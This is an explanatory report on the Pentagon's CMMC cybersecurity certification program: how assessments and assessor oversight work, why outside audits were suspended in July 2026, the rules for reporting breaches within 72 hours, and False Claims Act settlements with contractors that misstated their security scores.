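The molding company's assessment would go roughly as follows under the program rule.

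1. **Scoping.** The company lists the computers, people and places that handle CUI, and the systems that protect them. Factory machines can count as specialized equipment. The company describes these in its security plan, and the assessors review the description without testing the machines against all 110 requirements.
2. **Hiring an assessor.** It picks a C3PAO, perhaps from the online marketplace of the Cyber AB, the private nonprofit that authorizes these firms for the Pentagon. The firm's code of conduct requires it to avoid conflicts of interest, so it shouldn't assess a company that it helped to prepare.
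3. **Preparation.** The lead assessor, who must have at least five years of cybersecurity experience and three of assessment or audit work, agrees on the boundary with the company. The team checks that the security plan and evidence are ready.
4. **Examination.** NIST's assessment guide divides the 110 requirements into 320 smaller statements, and each one has to be true. For multi-factor login, the assessors might read the policy, ask the administrator how a new employee gets a security key, and watch somebody log in. For patching, they can compare the results of vulnerability scans with the dates on which the company installed the fixes.
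5. **Scoring.** The team marks each requirement "met", "not met" or "not applicable". The company has ten business days to produce further evidence for a failed requirement, provided the team hasn't delivered its report.
6. **Review.** A certified assessor who wasn't on the team checks the work, and the firm sends the results to a Pentagon database.
7. **Result.** With all 110 points the company gets a certificate. If it gets a conditional status instead, the assessors return within 180 days to check the unfinished items. It can appeal to the firm, and then to the Cyber AB.
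8. **Upkeep.** The certificate lasts three years, counted from the conditional status if there was one. A senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

The assessment depends heavily on the first step. If the molding company's engineers email drawings from accounts outside the declared boundary, the assessors may never look at those accounts. They can ask staff how they send files, but employees may not know that a particular file is CUI, or may describe the policy instead of what they actually do.

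Most companies seem to need help to pass. In the CyberSheath survey, 63 percent of contractors that had completed an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt, and 97 percent had used a managed service provider or adviser to prepare, MeriTalk reported. These companies went first, so they were probably better prepared than the rest.

### Who checks the assessors

A company that wanted to become a C3PAO had to meet 12 requirements. The Cyber AB checked ten, including insurance, foreign ownership and qualified staff. The Pentagon ran a background check, and DIBCAC inspected the candidate's own network against the 110 requirements. The Cyber AB gets no pay under its contract with the Pentagon and charges candidates application and activation fees, so it has a financial reason to authorize more firms. The inspector general didn't find that this had affected its decisions.

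The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) covered 11 of the 48 firms authorized by September 2023, and the sample was again not random. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file for two firms, and its chief executive suggested the documents might have been lost when it changed computer systems. For four firms, it hadn't verified that the person responsible for quality control was certified. Pentagon officials said they had told the Cyber AB about this requirement, but they had never put it in writing.

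The Cyber AB also had a poor way of confirming that qualified people worked at a firm. For staff employees, it asked for a business email address and accepted anyone whose address matched the firm's usual format. A former employee whose account was still open would have passed. The lapse is embarrassing because the program was created when the Pentagon could no longer rely on companies' statements about themselves.

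The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three candidates and disagreed with it on two of 330 decisions. Both concerned a requirement to disable accounts after a set period of inactivity. One candidate, a two-person firm, had never defined the period. Another had a rule for individual accounts but none for shared accounts. DIBCAC's parent agency conceded the first error but disputed the second, because the candidate's cloud system didn't allow shared accounts. Two disagreements in 330 suggest the government's assessors were fairly reliable, but a candidate had to meet every requirement, so in the auditors' view both firms should have failed.

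The audit covered authorizations granted before the program rule took effect. The Pentagon said every firm would have to be reauthorized, with a check on who performed quality control, before it could issue CMMC certificates. But it rejected the recommendation to verify employment records, preferring to rely on an international accreditation standard that the Cyber AB didn't have to meet until December 2026 at the earliest. Five of the ten recommendations were unresolved when the audit came out.

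In March 2026, GAO found that the Pentagon's planning covered six of the seven elements of a good strategy but only partly covered the seventh, outside factors that could derail the program. These included too few private assessors, small companies leaving defense work, and the move to Revision 3 of the NIST standard. The Cyber AB expected to need up to a year to update its training and exams for that revision. Officials said they hadn't assessed such factors because the Pentagon couldn't control them. GAO replied that this was why the Pentagon needed a plan for them, and the Pentagon accepted the recommendation.

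Few of the government's staff had learned how the program worked. The CMMC office wanted 70 percent of the intended audience, or about 113,000 people, to take the introductory course within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, seven months after the course opened, 267 had completed it. The course was voluntary, although its audience included the officials who decide which level a contract needs. Those officials may send weapons data to a company that nobody has inspected if they choose too low a level, or make a small supplier pay for an assessment it doesn't need if they choose one that is too high.

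If outside problems became serious, officials planned to waive the assessments for some contracts. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose of verifying what companies had been claiming since 2017. Under the Pentagon's guidance, waivers were also inappropriate for contracts that only companies cleared for classified work could perform. A subcontractor doing unclassified work on such a contract would still need its assessment, even if no assessor was available.

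## Why the Pentagon suspended outside audits in 2026

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended outside audits that it had spent about seven years preparing. In November, the audits would have become a routine condition of contracts involving sensitive weapons data. Officials' main reasons were that the audits cost small companies too much and that there were too few assessors to carry them out. The shortage of assessors is well supported, but the evidence that the audits cost too much is thinner, and most of the cost probably comes from security requirements that are still in force.

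### What stopped and what stayed

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Michael Duffey, its head of acquisition, jointly announced the decision. They suspended Phase 2 and every later stage of the program, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). They kept the self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Clause 7012 and its security requirements also stayed in force, and the Pentagon's "Brilliant at the Basics" list became an interim benchmark, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

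Some contracts already required a certificate. Contracting officers had to remove that requirement before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change, according to *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, a memo by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Contractors had to comply until the requirement was removed.

The Pentagon also created a task force to review the whole program within 60 days. Its members came from the Pentagon's acquisition, intelligence, legal and technology offices, the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies would not name them but promised to publish their report. She and Duffey did not rule out cancelling CMMC, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. The same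 article reports that on the day of the announcement, her office had not yet told the Cyber AB, the nonprofit that authorizes the assessors.

The task force asked industry to comment on seven questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy published. They covered the most prohibitive costs, the controls that reduced risk most and least, and changes that would "drastically reduce costs" for smaller companies. None was about what outside assessors had found that companies had missed.

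According to Harper, Davies said in September that the request drew about 1,100 responses totaling more than 10,000 pages, and that over half of respondents supported a pause and some reform. Companies with complaints are the most likely to answer a request titled *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden*, so this majority is weak evidence of what contractors as a whole think.

On September 3, John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, revised the class deviation on security clauses and told contracting officers to take third-party assessments out of contracts. Washington Technology argued that this made the suspension harder to reverse, but the July version already contained a similar instruction, and the Pentagon can rescind a deviation with another memorandum. Permanently redesigning the program would be harder because it would probably require new regulations,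 and the last round took years.

The task force's report was due on September 11, but the Pentagon had adopted none of its proposals when Federal News Network reported on them in late October. The deviation has no end date, so certificates did not become a general requirement on November 10.

### Whether there were enough assessors

Davies told reporters that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and that only about 100 assessors could do them. The comparison is misleading because the 100 are assessment firms, not individual assessors. In August, the Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and more than 1,100 certified assessors.

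The number of companies is also uncertain. According to a comment quoted in the Department of Defense's *DoD Responses to Public Comment*, a Pentagon filing gave an average of 10,942 Level 2 certification assessments a year, with about 526 hours of work on each. Over the seven years in the Pentagon's cost analysis, that makes about 76,600 companies if each is counted once, or roughly 35 percent of the 220,000 in the 2024 rule. The same share of the 337,968 companies in the 2025 rule would be about 118,000, which may explain Davies's higher figure, although the 2025 total includes losing bidders.

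| Quantity | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Companies needing a certificate | About 76,600 | Pentagon filing, over seven years |
| Authorized assessment firms | Over 110 | Cyber AB, August 2026 |
| Certified assessors | Over 1,100 | Cyber AB, August 2026 |
| Certificates issued since early 2025 | About 2,000 | Cyber AB, August 2026 |
| Certificates a year at that pace | About 1,300 | Calculation |
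| Possible assessments a year | 4,400 to 8,800 | If teams of three each finish one or two a month |
| Average assessments expected a year | 10,942 | Pentagon filing |
| Renewals a year once every company has a certificate | About 25,500 | One renewal every three years |

At the pace of the first year and a half, certifying 76,600 companies would have taken almost 60 years. But that pace partly reflects weak demand, since few contracts required a certificate before Phase 2. The range of 4,400 to 8,800 is a better estimate of the assessors' capacity, though a generous one, because it assumes all 1,100 work full time on assessments.

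The shortage of assessors was real but less urgent than Davies suggested. Companies would have needed a certificate only when they bid on a contract that required one, and contracting officers could have postponed some of those requirements. The Cyber AB said there would be enough assessors by the end of 2028, but it offered no forecast to support that date. Renewals alone would eventually require about 3,200 assessors, even if every team of three finished two assessments a month.

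The Pentagon could have eased the shortage without suspending outside audits. Its rules require at least three certified assessors for each assessment, including one who reviews the work. The Cyber AB proposed a minimum of two for small, well-organized companies. If every assessment needed only two, the same 1,100 people could complete up to 13,200 a year, more than the number expected in the filing. The Cyber AB also wanted to replace the government background investigation, which takes several months, with a commercial one. It argued that contractors' own employees handle CUI without a government investigation, while assessors usually see no CUI.

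The shortage was no surprise, and GAO lists its March 2026 recommendation to plan for such problems as still open.

### What compliance costs, and who was leaving

Davies, citing the SBA, said that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized companies more than $7 billion a year. She also said that SBA Administrator Kelly Loeffler had toured such companies around the country and that they raised CMMC more than any other topic. The official announcement went further, stating that data, including SBA reports, "confirmed" that compliance was forcing innovative companies out of defense work.

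Neither the announcement nor DefenseScoop's account of the briefing gives the number of companies that left. Conversations on a tour are good evidence that owners were worried, but an owner who complains about a rule may still comply with it. But departures are hard to count, because a software startup with plenty of commercial customers may read the requirements and never bid, which no contract database would show. Duffey's argument is mainly about such companies. He wants the Pentagon to buy from them quickly, and called the security rules a barrier to entry for startups and nontraditional manufacturers.

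It is less clear that the audits were the barrier. $7 billion a year spread over 100,000 companies is about $70,000 each. PreVeil, a company that sells compliance software, puts the price of an outside assessment at $30,000 to $50,000. A certificate lasts three years, so the assessment would cost about $10,000 to $17,000 a year, less than a quarter of the $70,000. The rest presumably pays for software, staff, advisers and paperwork, and a company needs much of that under clause 7012 even without an audit.

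The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same 110 requirements, listed its biggest costs as an outside IT provider, Microsoft licenses for a secure environment, writing documents, and a practice assessment. The list includes no fee for the official assessment because the government carried it out. Only the practice assessment and some of the documents related to being assessed rather than to meeting the requirements.

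Contractors recover some of their compliance costs from the government through higher prices. Stacy Bostjanick, a Pentagon official working on CMMC, said in 2025 that contractors would pass on these costs and that weapons programs needed larger budgets to cover them (Federal News Network, *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative*, 2025). This helps large prime contractors more than small suppliers, because a supplier has to pay for compliance before it wins the work and its customer may refuse a higher price.

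Davies also objected to the audits for reasons other than price. She criticized one-time checks, and in September she told a conference that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a production line running during an attack.

Her criticism of one-time checks is fair, and the Cyber AB partly agreed. A certified company that makes a significant change to its network must pay for a complete new assessment, which discourages it from improving its security. The Cyber AB proposed that assessors check only what has changed and that companies with continuous monitoring face fewer checks. But self-assessments, which remain the main check while the audits are suspended, are also one-time checks. Her criticism is at least as good a reason to add monitoring to the audits as to drop them.

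The point about production lines is correct, but it concerns a different risk from the one that led the Pentagon to create CMMC. Companies were losing weapons data, and a factory that can keep working through an attack may still have its drawings stolen.

### The case for keeping the audits

The Cyber AB argued that private assessors are the only option left, because self-assessment has already failed and the government can't build an inspection force large enough to visit every company.

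It supported this with its own experience, admitting that its self-assessments had been less rigorous and detailed than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. This admission is useful because an organization that oversees security assessors should be better than most at assessing itself. It blamed a conflict of interest that exists in most companies: the IT staff who fill in the score are reporting on their own work, and their bosses may treat every gap as a failure.

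It also pointed out that about 80 percent of the authorized assessment firms are small businesses that had passed the same assessment. This is weaker evidence because those firms chose to specialize in security, while a machine shop has to hire the expertise. Some candidate firms also failed the assessment.

The Cyber AB and its assessors depend on the audits for their income, so their opinion should carry somewhat less weight. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, has less at stake. Several government bodies had assessed MITRE, and in its comments on the proposed rule it called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for ensuring that contractors meet clause 7012. Arrington, the former chief information officer, wrote after the suspension that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Professional Services Council, a contractors'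 association, wanted the Pentagon to run the program better without postponing or weakening the requirements, according to Secureframe (2026).

Because of the suspension, about 2,000 companies that had already paid for certificates may now have to bid against competitors that did not. Davies told reporters that their money was not wasted, because their security had improved. It may have, but they could have improved it without paying an assessor. If the Pentagon sets another deadline, companies will have a reason to wait, because those that waited this time saved money.

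The assessors may also leave. The Cyber AB warned that they could not survive another long pause while the Pentagon wrote new rules, and it asked that existing certificates keep their value. If many assessors find other work, the shortage that helped justify the suspension will be worse when audits resume.

### Flexible rules and better self-assessments

EDUCAUSE, the universities' technology association, took a different position from both sides. It told the Pentagon that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves, Cummings reports. Universities have to maintain security plans, lists of unfinished work, overlapping policies and evidence for auditors, and EDUCAUSE argued that they could spend some of that money on reducing risk instead. It also objected to requirements that assume an organization runs its own servers, because many small organizations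 rent everything from a cloud provider and can't change or document the provider's settings.

The Cyber AB, the accreditation body, made a similar complaint, although it has every reason to defend the assessments. It described writing risk assessments to match the wording of the requirements and the keywords that assessors looked for. The paperwork probably needs trimming if even the accreditation body felt it had to do this.

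EDUCAUSE had a mixed reaction to the suspension. Without outside audits, a university would avoid the assessment but still have to pay for the controls, and it could face a fraud case if its own score was wrong. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, from a North Carolina center that helps businesses win military contracts, also noted that a signed affirmation is a statement to the government, so more now depends on its accuracy. A certificate gives an honest but inexpert organization some assurance that it has read the requirements correctly. EDUCAUSE therefore asked for a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability for organizations that follow published guidance and document their efforts.

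PreVeil proposed a compromise. Small and medium-sized companies would assess themselves, but they would have to keep evidence the government could audit and would face real consequences for false statements. Larger companies would still need certificates. The Pentagon would begin by extending the self-assessment phase for 12 months.

This is more promising than the old self-scores, when officials saw little more than a total. A company that has to save a screenshot of its login settings, a vulnerability scan and the dates of its updates will find some of its own mistakes. But somebody still has to look at the evidence, or the requirement will deter only companies that expect a visit. The split by size is also hard to defend on security grounds, because a small company may hold the same drawing as a large one. PreVeil, which sells small companies software for preparing such evidence, would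 gain from the scheme.

### What contractors think of their own scores

Surveys published in August 2026 give some idea of how far the Pentagon can rely on self-assessments. The best-described one covered 302 contractors in May, two months before the suspension. CyberSheath commissioned it from Merrill Research. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported these results:

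| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Average self-assessed score | 51, up from 33 in 2025 |
| Very or extremely confident that the score is accurate | 65%, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024 |
| Completely prepared for certification | 1% |
| Compliance budget "just right" | 53% |
| Compliance budget more than enough | 24% |
| Average yearly compliance budget | $155,204 |
| Favor a legal minimum standard for contractors | 90% |
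| Want compliance to be easier to implement | 74% |

Contractors' self-assessed scores averaged 51, far below the passing score of 88 and close to the 49 of the invented bracket maker, which had a year-old flaw in its helpdesk software and a "guest" account. Contractors gave themselves these scores more than eight years after the deadline for meeting the standard, and a third weren't confident that their scores were right.

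The fall in confidence has at least two possible explanations. Contractors may have become more careless as they raised their scores, or they may have studied the requirements more closely because they expected an outside audit that November, and discovered how much they had misunderstood. If the second explanation is right, the prospect of an audit was already leading companies to assess themselves more honestly, and the suspension removed that incentive. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Merrill Research could help tell them apart by asking the same questions in 2027, when contractors no longer expect an audit.

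In the survey, 77 percent of contractors thought they were spending enough or more than enough, which counts against Davies and Duffey's argument. But nearly two-thirds of the sample were prime contractors, and it included no companies that had already left defense work. The average budget is also a poor guide to the situation of a ten-person shop. The small suppliers Duffey described could be in serious trouble without much effect on these figures.

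Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported on the CyberSheath survey and one by Kiteworks, another vendor, and considered their results consistent. The rising confidence in his title must be about something other than scores, since CyberSheath's respondents had become much less sure of theirs. Vendors have an interest in such findings, but the government inspectors, who had no such interest, also found that companies overrated themselves.

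### Checks that the smallest company can afford

Any program that shares sensitive material with many organizations has to check small ones as well as large ones, and checks cost small companies more relative to their size. A machine shop with $300,000 a year in defense sales and a 10 percent profit margin would spend 44 percent of its profit on a $40,000 assessment every three years. A prime contractor with a thousand times the sales and the same margin would spend 0.2 percent of its profit on a $200,000 assessment over the same period.

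The shop could raise its prices, give up defense work, or report a good score and hope nobody checks. If enough shops complain, officials come under pressure to drop the check for everyone, as happened in July 2026. A program therefore has to design checks its smallest participants can afford, or arrange for somebody else to pay.

The Cyber AB suggested tax credits or grants for small companies. The government already pays part of the cost through higher prices, but a grant would at least reach a subcontractor before it wins the work. The Cyber AB also suggested that the Pentagon consider dropping Level 1, arguing that ordinary contract paperwork may not be worth the cost of protecting it. That would leave more money and attention for CUI.

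Its most useful idea may be a secure environment, run by the government or a prime contractor, where small suppliers could work with protected files. Assessors could then inspect it once instead of inspecting dozens of separate networks. The machine shop would mainly have to control who logged in and what they copied out. The shop would still need a safe way to get the hole positions to its drilling machine. A break-in at the shared environment could also expose many suppliers' files.

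The Pentagon could also inspect companies at random. Its assessment center might manage about 300 inspections a year, judging by its past pace and planned growth. With a random sample of that size, the Pentagon could estimate what share of the 76,600 companies actually comply, to within about six percentage points. It has never had such an estimate, because its past samples were not random.

Random inspections would cost most small companies nothing but would deter few of them, since each company would have about a 1 in 255 chance of being inspected in a given year. If a company saved $50,000 a year by skipping controls and could be caught only through an inspection, the penalty it expected if caught would have to be nearly $13 million before complying became cheaper, which is more than most machine shops are worth.

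## Reporting breaches and punishing false statements

Under clause 7012, a contractor that discovers a break-in on a system holding weapons data must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours. If the company also misstated its security, the Justice Department can sue it for fraud. The July 2026 suspension of outside audits did not change the reporting requirement or the department's power to sue.

### The first 72 hours

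Suppose the molding company from the stealth aircraft example finds a strange program on the server that holds the panel drawing. The 72 hours start when the company discovers the incident, however long ago the intruder got in. The Department of Defense defines a cyber incident broadly enough to include a "potentially adverse effect" on a system, so the company has to report even if it can't tell whether anyone copied the drawing. It has five tasks:

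1. It searches for the computers, accounts and files that the intruder reached, including on other parts of its network.
2. It files a report on a Pentagon website, which goes to the Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3). This requires a special digital certificate, and DC3's *Report a Cyber Incident* gives a hotline for companies that don't have one.
3. It sends any malicious software it has isolated to DC3, and never to the contracting officer.
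4. It makes complete copies, called images, of the affected systems. It keeps them, along with any recorded network traffic, for at least 90 days after the report so that the Pentagon can ask for them.
5. If the Pentagon asks, it provides any further information or equipment that investigators need.

The molding company only has to give the prime contractor the number that the Pentagon assigns to the report. This protects the company's business secrets, but the prime can't learn from the number what the intruder took or whether it is safe to keep sending the company files.

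A company may fear that reporting a break-in will count against it. Under *Subpart 204.73*, the Pentagon's instructions to contracting officers (renumbered in 2026), a report is not by itself evidence of poor security. But the system images may still show that the company lacked controls it had claimed to have. A company with an inflated score therefore has a reason to decide that a strange program isn't an incident.

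### Working out the damage

DC3 stores each report in a secret-level database and forwards it to other Pentagon offices. Since 2019 it has also had to alert designated leaders within three business days to the most serious cases, such as a significant loss of CUI or a new hacking technique. Companies cleared for classified work must separately tell DCSA about suspected espionage, even if it involves only an unclassified system.

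The Pentagon decides case by case whether to assess the damage to a weapons program. If it does, the contracting officer asks the company for the images and traffic records. Clause 7012 contains no method for the assessment, which presumably has two parts. Investigators first work out which files the intruder copied, which may be impossible if the intruder encrypted them on the way out, as in the F-35 thefts. People who know the weapon then judge what a rival could learn from those files.

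The second part also depends on what the rival has stolen from other suppliers, so the assessors need prompt and complete reports from every company it stole from.

### Late and incomplete reports

They often don't get them. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) studied a representative sample of the more than 1,500 mandatory reports that contractors filed between September 2015 and the end of 2021. Its estimates have a margin of error of up to eight percentage points.

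| Finding | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Arrived more than 4 days after discovery | 51% |
| Arrived more than 20 days after discovery | 20% |
| Company didn't know whether the attack had succeeded | 55% |
| Company didn't know whether the attack affected protected information | 21% |
| No clear answer about which military programs were involved | 20% |
| No contract details or government contact | 13% |
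| Company later sent a follow-up report | 11% |

The many unknown outcomes are partly excusable. DC3 officials told the auditors that it was unrealistic to expect all the answers within three days, and that complete information usually mattered more than speed. If so, follow-up reports are essential, but only about one report in nine had any. DC3's analysts asked companies for the missing details themselves, and some companies didn't reply.

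DC3 can't enforce the deadline. That is the job of the contracting officer, who oversees a contract with the prime and may not know that a third-tier machine shop is working under it.

Companies also disagreed about what they had to report. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. Several contractors found the code on their systems but didn't report it, because they hadn't seen it run or seen any data leave. Others counted the 72 hours from the end of an internal review, which delayed their reports by weeks. The transport contractors in the Senate inquiry had misread an earlier reporting clause in much the same way.

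Contractors probably miss or fail to report most intrusions. They filed about 240 mandatory reports a year, or roughly one for every 320 of the 76,600 companies that the Pentagon expected to need a certificate. The Senate inquiry, by contrast, found at least 20 successful intrusions in one year among about 80 transport contractors. Those companies were unusually attractive targets, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Contractors also sent 4,371 voluntary reports about activity below the mandatory threshold, so at least some of them were watching closely.

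The Pentagon's own record was mixed. DC3 followed its procedures, but the military units that monitor contractors' connections to the Pentagon's network didn't share what they found with DC3 or DCSA. DC3 officials hadn't known those units were reporting such incidents. Auditors also identified 30 attacks on the Pentagon's own networks that called for a special report to commanders, and the responsible units had failed to write one for 29 of them.

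Some of this has improved. DC3 now briefs other agencies on contractors' reports twice a week, and in July 2024 it began alerting Cyber Command to high-profile cases before sending out formal notices. The Pentagon also started educational briefings for contractors and offered them free security services. GAO accepted these steps as sufficient and closed its recommendation on late and incomplete reports, but it cited no new figures on whether contractors were reporting faster or more completely.

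### Free help for contractors

DC3 runs a program that shares threat information with defense companies. According to DC3's *DIB Support and Resources*, its free services include a structured review of a company's security and real-time monitoring of network traffic for known malicious sources and destinations. The monitoring service can block malicious traffic if the company wants, and it shares its findings anonymously. The National Security Agency also offers free services to contractors.

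Unlike the compliance checks, the monitoring might find an intruder already in the network. It works best against attackers who reuse known addresses, so a careful spy service could avoid it. It also wouldn't have fixed the Australian company's default passwords.

The program's last publicized milestone was enrolling its 1,000th voluntary partner, which HSToday reported in November 2022. A thousand companies is about half a percent of the defense industrial base. The program worked with cleared contractors, at first mostly large ones, though recent growth had come from small and medium-sized companies. GAO says the free services reduce the number of incidents but gives no measurements.

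### How a security failure becomes fraud

The False Claims Act prohibits knowingly submitting a false claim for government money or causing someone else to submit one. In cybersecurity cases, the false claim is usually an invoice. A contractor that bills the Pentagon under a contract with clause 7012 implies that it has protected the data as the contract requires. If it knows it hasn't, the government can treat the invoice as false, even if the goods have no defects and nobody has stolen the data.

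Under the act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. An administrator who studies a requirement and honestly misreads it has probably not committed fraud, but a company that reports a perfect score without looking at its network may have.

The act also reaches companies that have no contract with the government. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company, supplied parts to prime contractors and allegedly failed to protect the drawings for those parts. According to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*, the government alleged that the company had caused others to submit false claims, so the act could apply even if the company never billed the Pentagon itself. Such a suit is one of the few ways the government can act directly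 against a lower-tier company.

Insiders bring most of the cases. A private person can file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department investigates and may take over the case. The whistleblower gets 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, according to Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *Our Successes*. Brian Markus, a former employee of the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, litigated his own case until the company settled on the second day of trial. He received $2.61 million, or 29 percent of the settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*.

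### MORSECORP's 246-point error

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, meaning it had lost only six of a possible 313 points. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, a loss of 252 points.

MORSECORP left the score of 104 in the government's database for another 11 months. Its head of security filed a whistleblower complaint in January 2023, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, and the government sent a subpoena about two months later. The company corrected the score in June.

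MORSECORP settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million, and the whistleblower received $851,000 of that. Most companies that settle admit nothing, but MORSECORP accepted responsibility for a list of facts in the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. For more than four years, it had used an outside email provider without making sure the provider met the Pentagon's requirements. Until January 2021, the month it reported its score of 104, it also had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems, even though a score requires one.

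The consultant's letter makes it unusually clear that the company knew. Before July 2022 it might have argued that it had misunderstood the requirements, but after that it knew the government was relying on a wrong number.

### The main settlements

The Justice Department made such cases a priority in October 2021, when it launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. The table lists the main settlements with defense contractors since then.

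| Date | Contractor | Amount | Main allegation | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance | Former employee |
| October 2024 | Penn State | $1.25 million | Missing controls, false dates for fixing them | Former chief information officer of a university laboratory |
| March 2025 | MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Missing controls, score of 104 instead of −142 | Head of security |
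| May 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | No security plan for a system used on 29 contracts | Former director of engineering |
| July 2025 | Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant | $1.75 million | Missing controls, files given to an unauthorized foreign company | The companies' own disclosure |
| September 2025 | Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | No antivirus software, false score of 98 | Two former members of the security team |
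| December 2025 | Swiss Automation | $421,234 | Poorly protected drawings | Former quality-control manager |
| June 2026 | Logzone | $507,144 | Missing controls | Government assessors |
| September 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million | Two networks below the NIST standard | Former employee |
| November 2026 | ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | Failure to meet security requirements | Whistleblower |

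The ILC companies worked for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA (Smoak 2026, *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*). Their parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling and admitted no liability (Starks 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). Johnson Controls, which supplies heating and cooling systems, and two subsidiaries also agreed to pay $5 million over contracts with the Pentagon and other agencies. Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny* dates the contracts from 2018 to 2025.

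The university cases show that a score can mislead in ways other than being too high. Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its whole campus. The government alleged that the campus had no single IT system and that the score described a "fictitious" environment that held no defense data. A Georgia Tech laboratory doing cyber-defense research for the Pentagon allegedly went without antivirus software until December 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. Penn State reported that some controls were missing but allegedly gave false dates for introducing them and failed to carry out its plans, according to the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*.

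Logzone, a small logistics company in Alabama, is the only contractor in the table whose case began with a government inspection. It gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, but DIBCAC scored it at −170 in February 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026). The government alleged that the failures continued until March 2025, more than a year after DIBCAC found them (Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*).

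### Whether the penalties deter

By a rough estimate, Logzone paid about as much as a small company would save by not complying for the period covered by the government's allegations. *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that compliance costs a small company about $388,600 if it assesses itself, or about $130,000 a year over the three years that a self-assessment lasts. The allegations covered 47 months, during which compliance would have cost about $507,000.

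On these figures, a company that cheated and got caught would roughly break even, before legal fees. The estimate may be too high, since the agency welcomed the suspension of the audits and had reason to stress their cost. Logzone may also have spent something on security. Its two Navy contracts brought in only about $682,000. If the estimate is right, an honest company would have spent three-quarters of that on security and probably shouldn't have bid. A bigger fine would discourage cheating here but wouldn't give the Navy a secure supplier.

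The penalties are low partly because of how the Justice Department calculates them. Courts can award three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, but settlements typically come to about double the loss, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. Logzone paid exactly twice the restitution, and Honeywell 2.1 times. The loss is also hard to prove when nobody has stolen anything. Crowell & Moring (2024) suggested that the lack of a breach may have reduced Penn State's payment, and Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) called Georgia Tech's amount surprisingly small.

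Detection is the bigger weakness. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counted MORSECORP's settlement as only the ninth under the 2021 initiative. The pace has since increased, with nine cybersecurity settlements worth more than $52 million in fiscal year 2025, but not all of them involved weapons work. Constantine Cannon's list includes health companies such as Health Net, which paid $11.3 million, and Illumina, which paid $9.8 million.

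Nobody knows how many contractors knowingly misstate their security. If one in ten of the 76,600 companies did, and the Justice Department settled with nine of them a year, each would have about a 1 in 850 chance of paying in a given year. The true risk is somewhat higher, because some cases are still under seal. Honeywell, for example, settled more than four years after the March 2022 complaint against it. But even if the risk were ten times higher, most of the companies making false statements would go decades without paying a settlement.

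The Justice Department tries to encourage companies to disclose their own violations. Aero Turbine, which repairs engines for the Air Force, and its owner did so and paid only about 1.5 times the loss. A company that cared only about money would accept those terms if it thought its chance of being caught was above 75 percent, because a 75 percent chance of paying double the loss costs 1.5 times the loss on average. A company that already knows an employee is talking to a lawyer might think its chance of being caught is that high, but few others would.

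Other consequences may deter companies more than the payment does. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell leaves the government free to bring criminal charges, sue individuals or ban the company from federal contracts. For a company that depends on defense work, a ban would be far worse than a fine. Honeywell also had to pay $350,000 toward the whistleblower's legal costs, and it can't charge any of its settlement or legal defense costs to government contracts. Contractors can often recover the cost of compliance through higher prices, so this restriction makes honesty more attractive than a direct comparison of costs suggests.

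Because enforcement relies on whistleblowers, deterrence is probably strongest at large companies, where many employees understand the security rules and large contracts can lead to large rewards. The whistleblower at Raytheon received $1,512,000, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. The one at Swiss Automation received $65,291, more than three years after filing. At a company with one IT person, that person may have calculated the security score and be the only employee who knows it is wrong.

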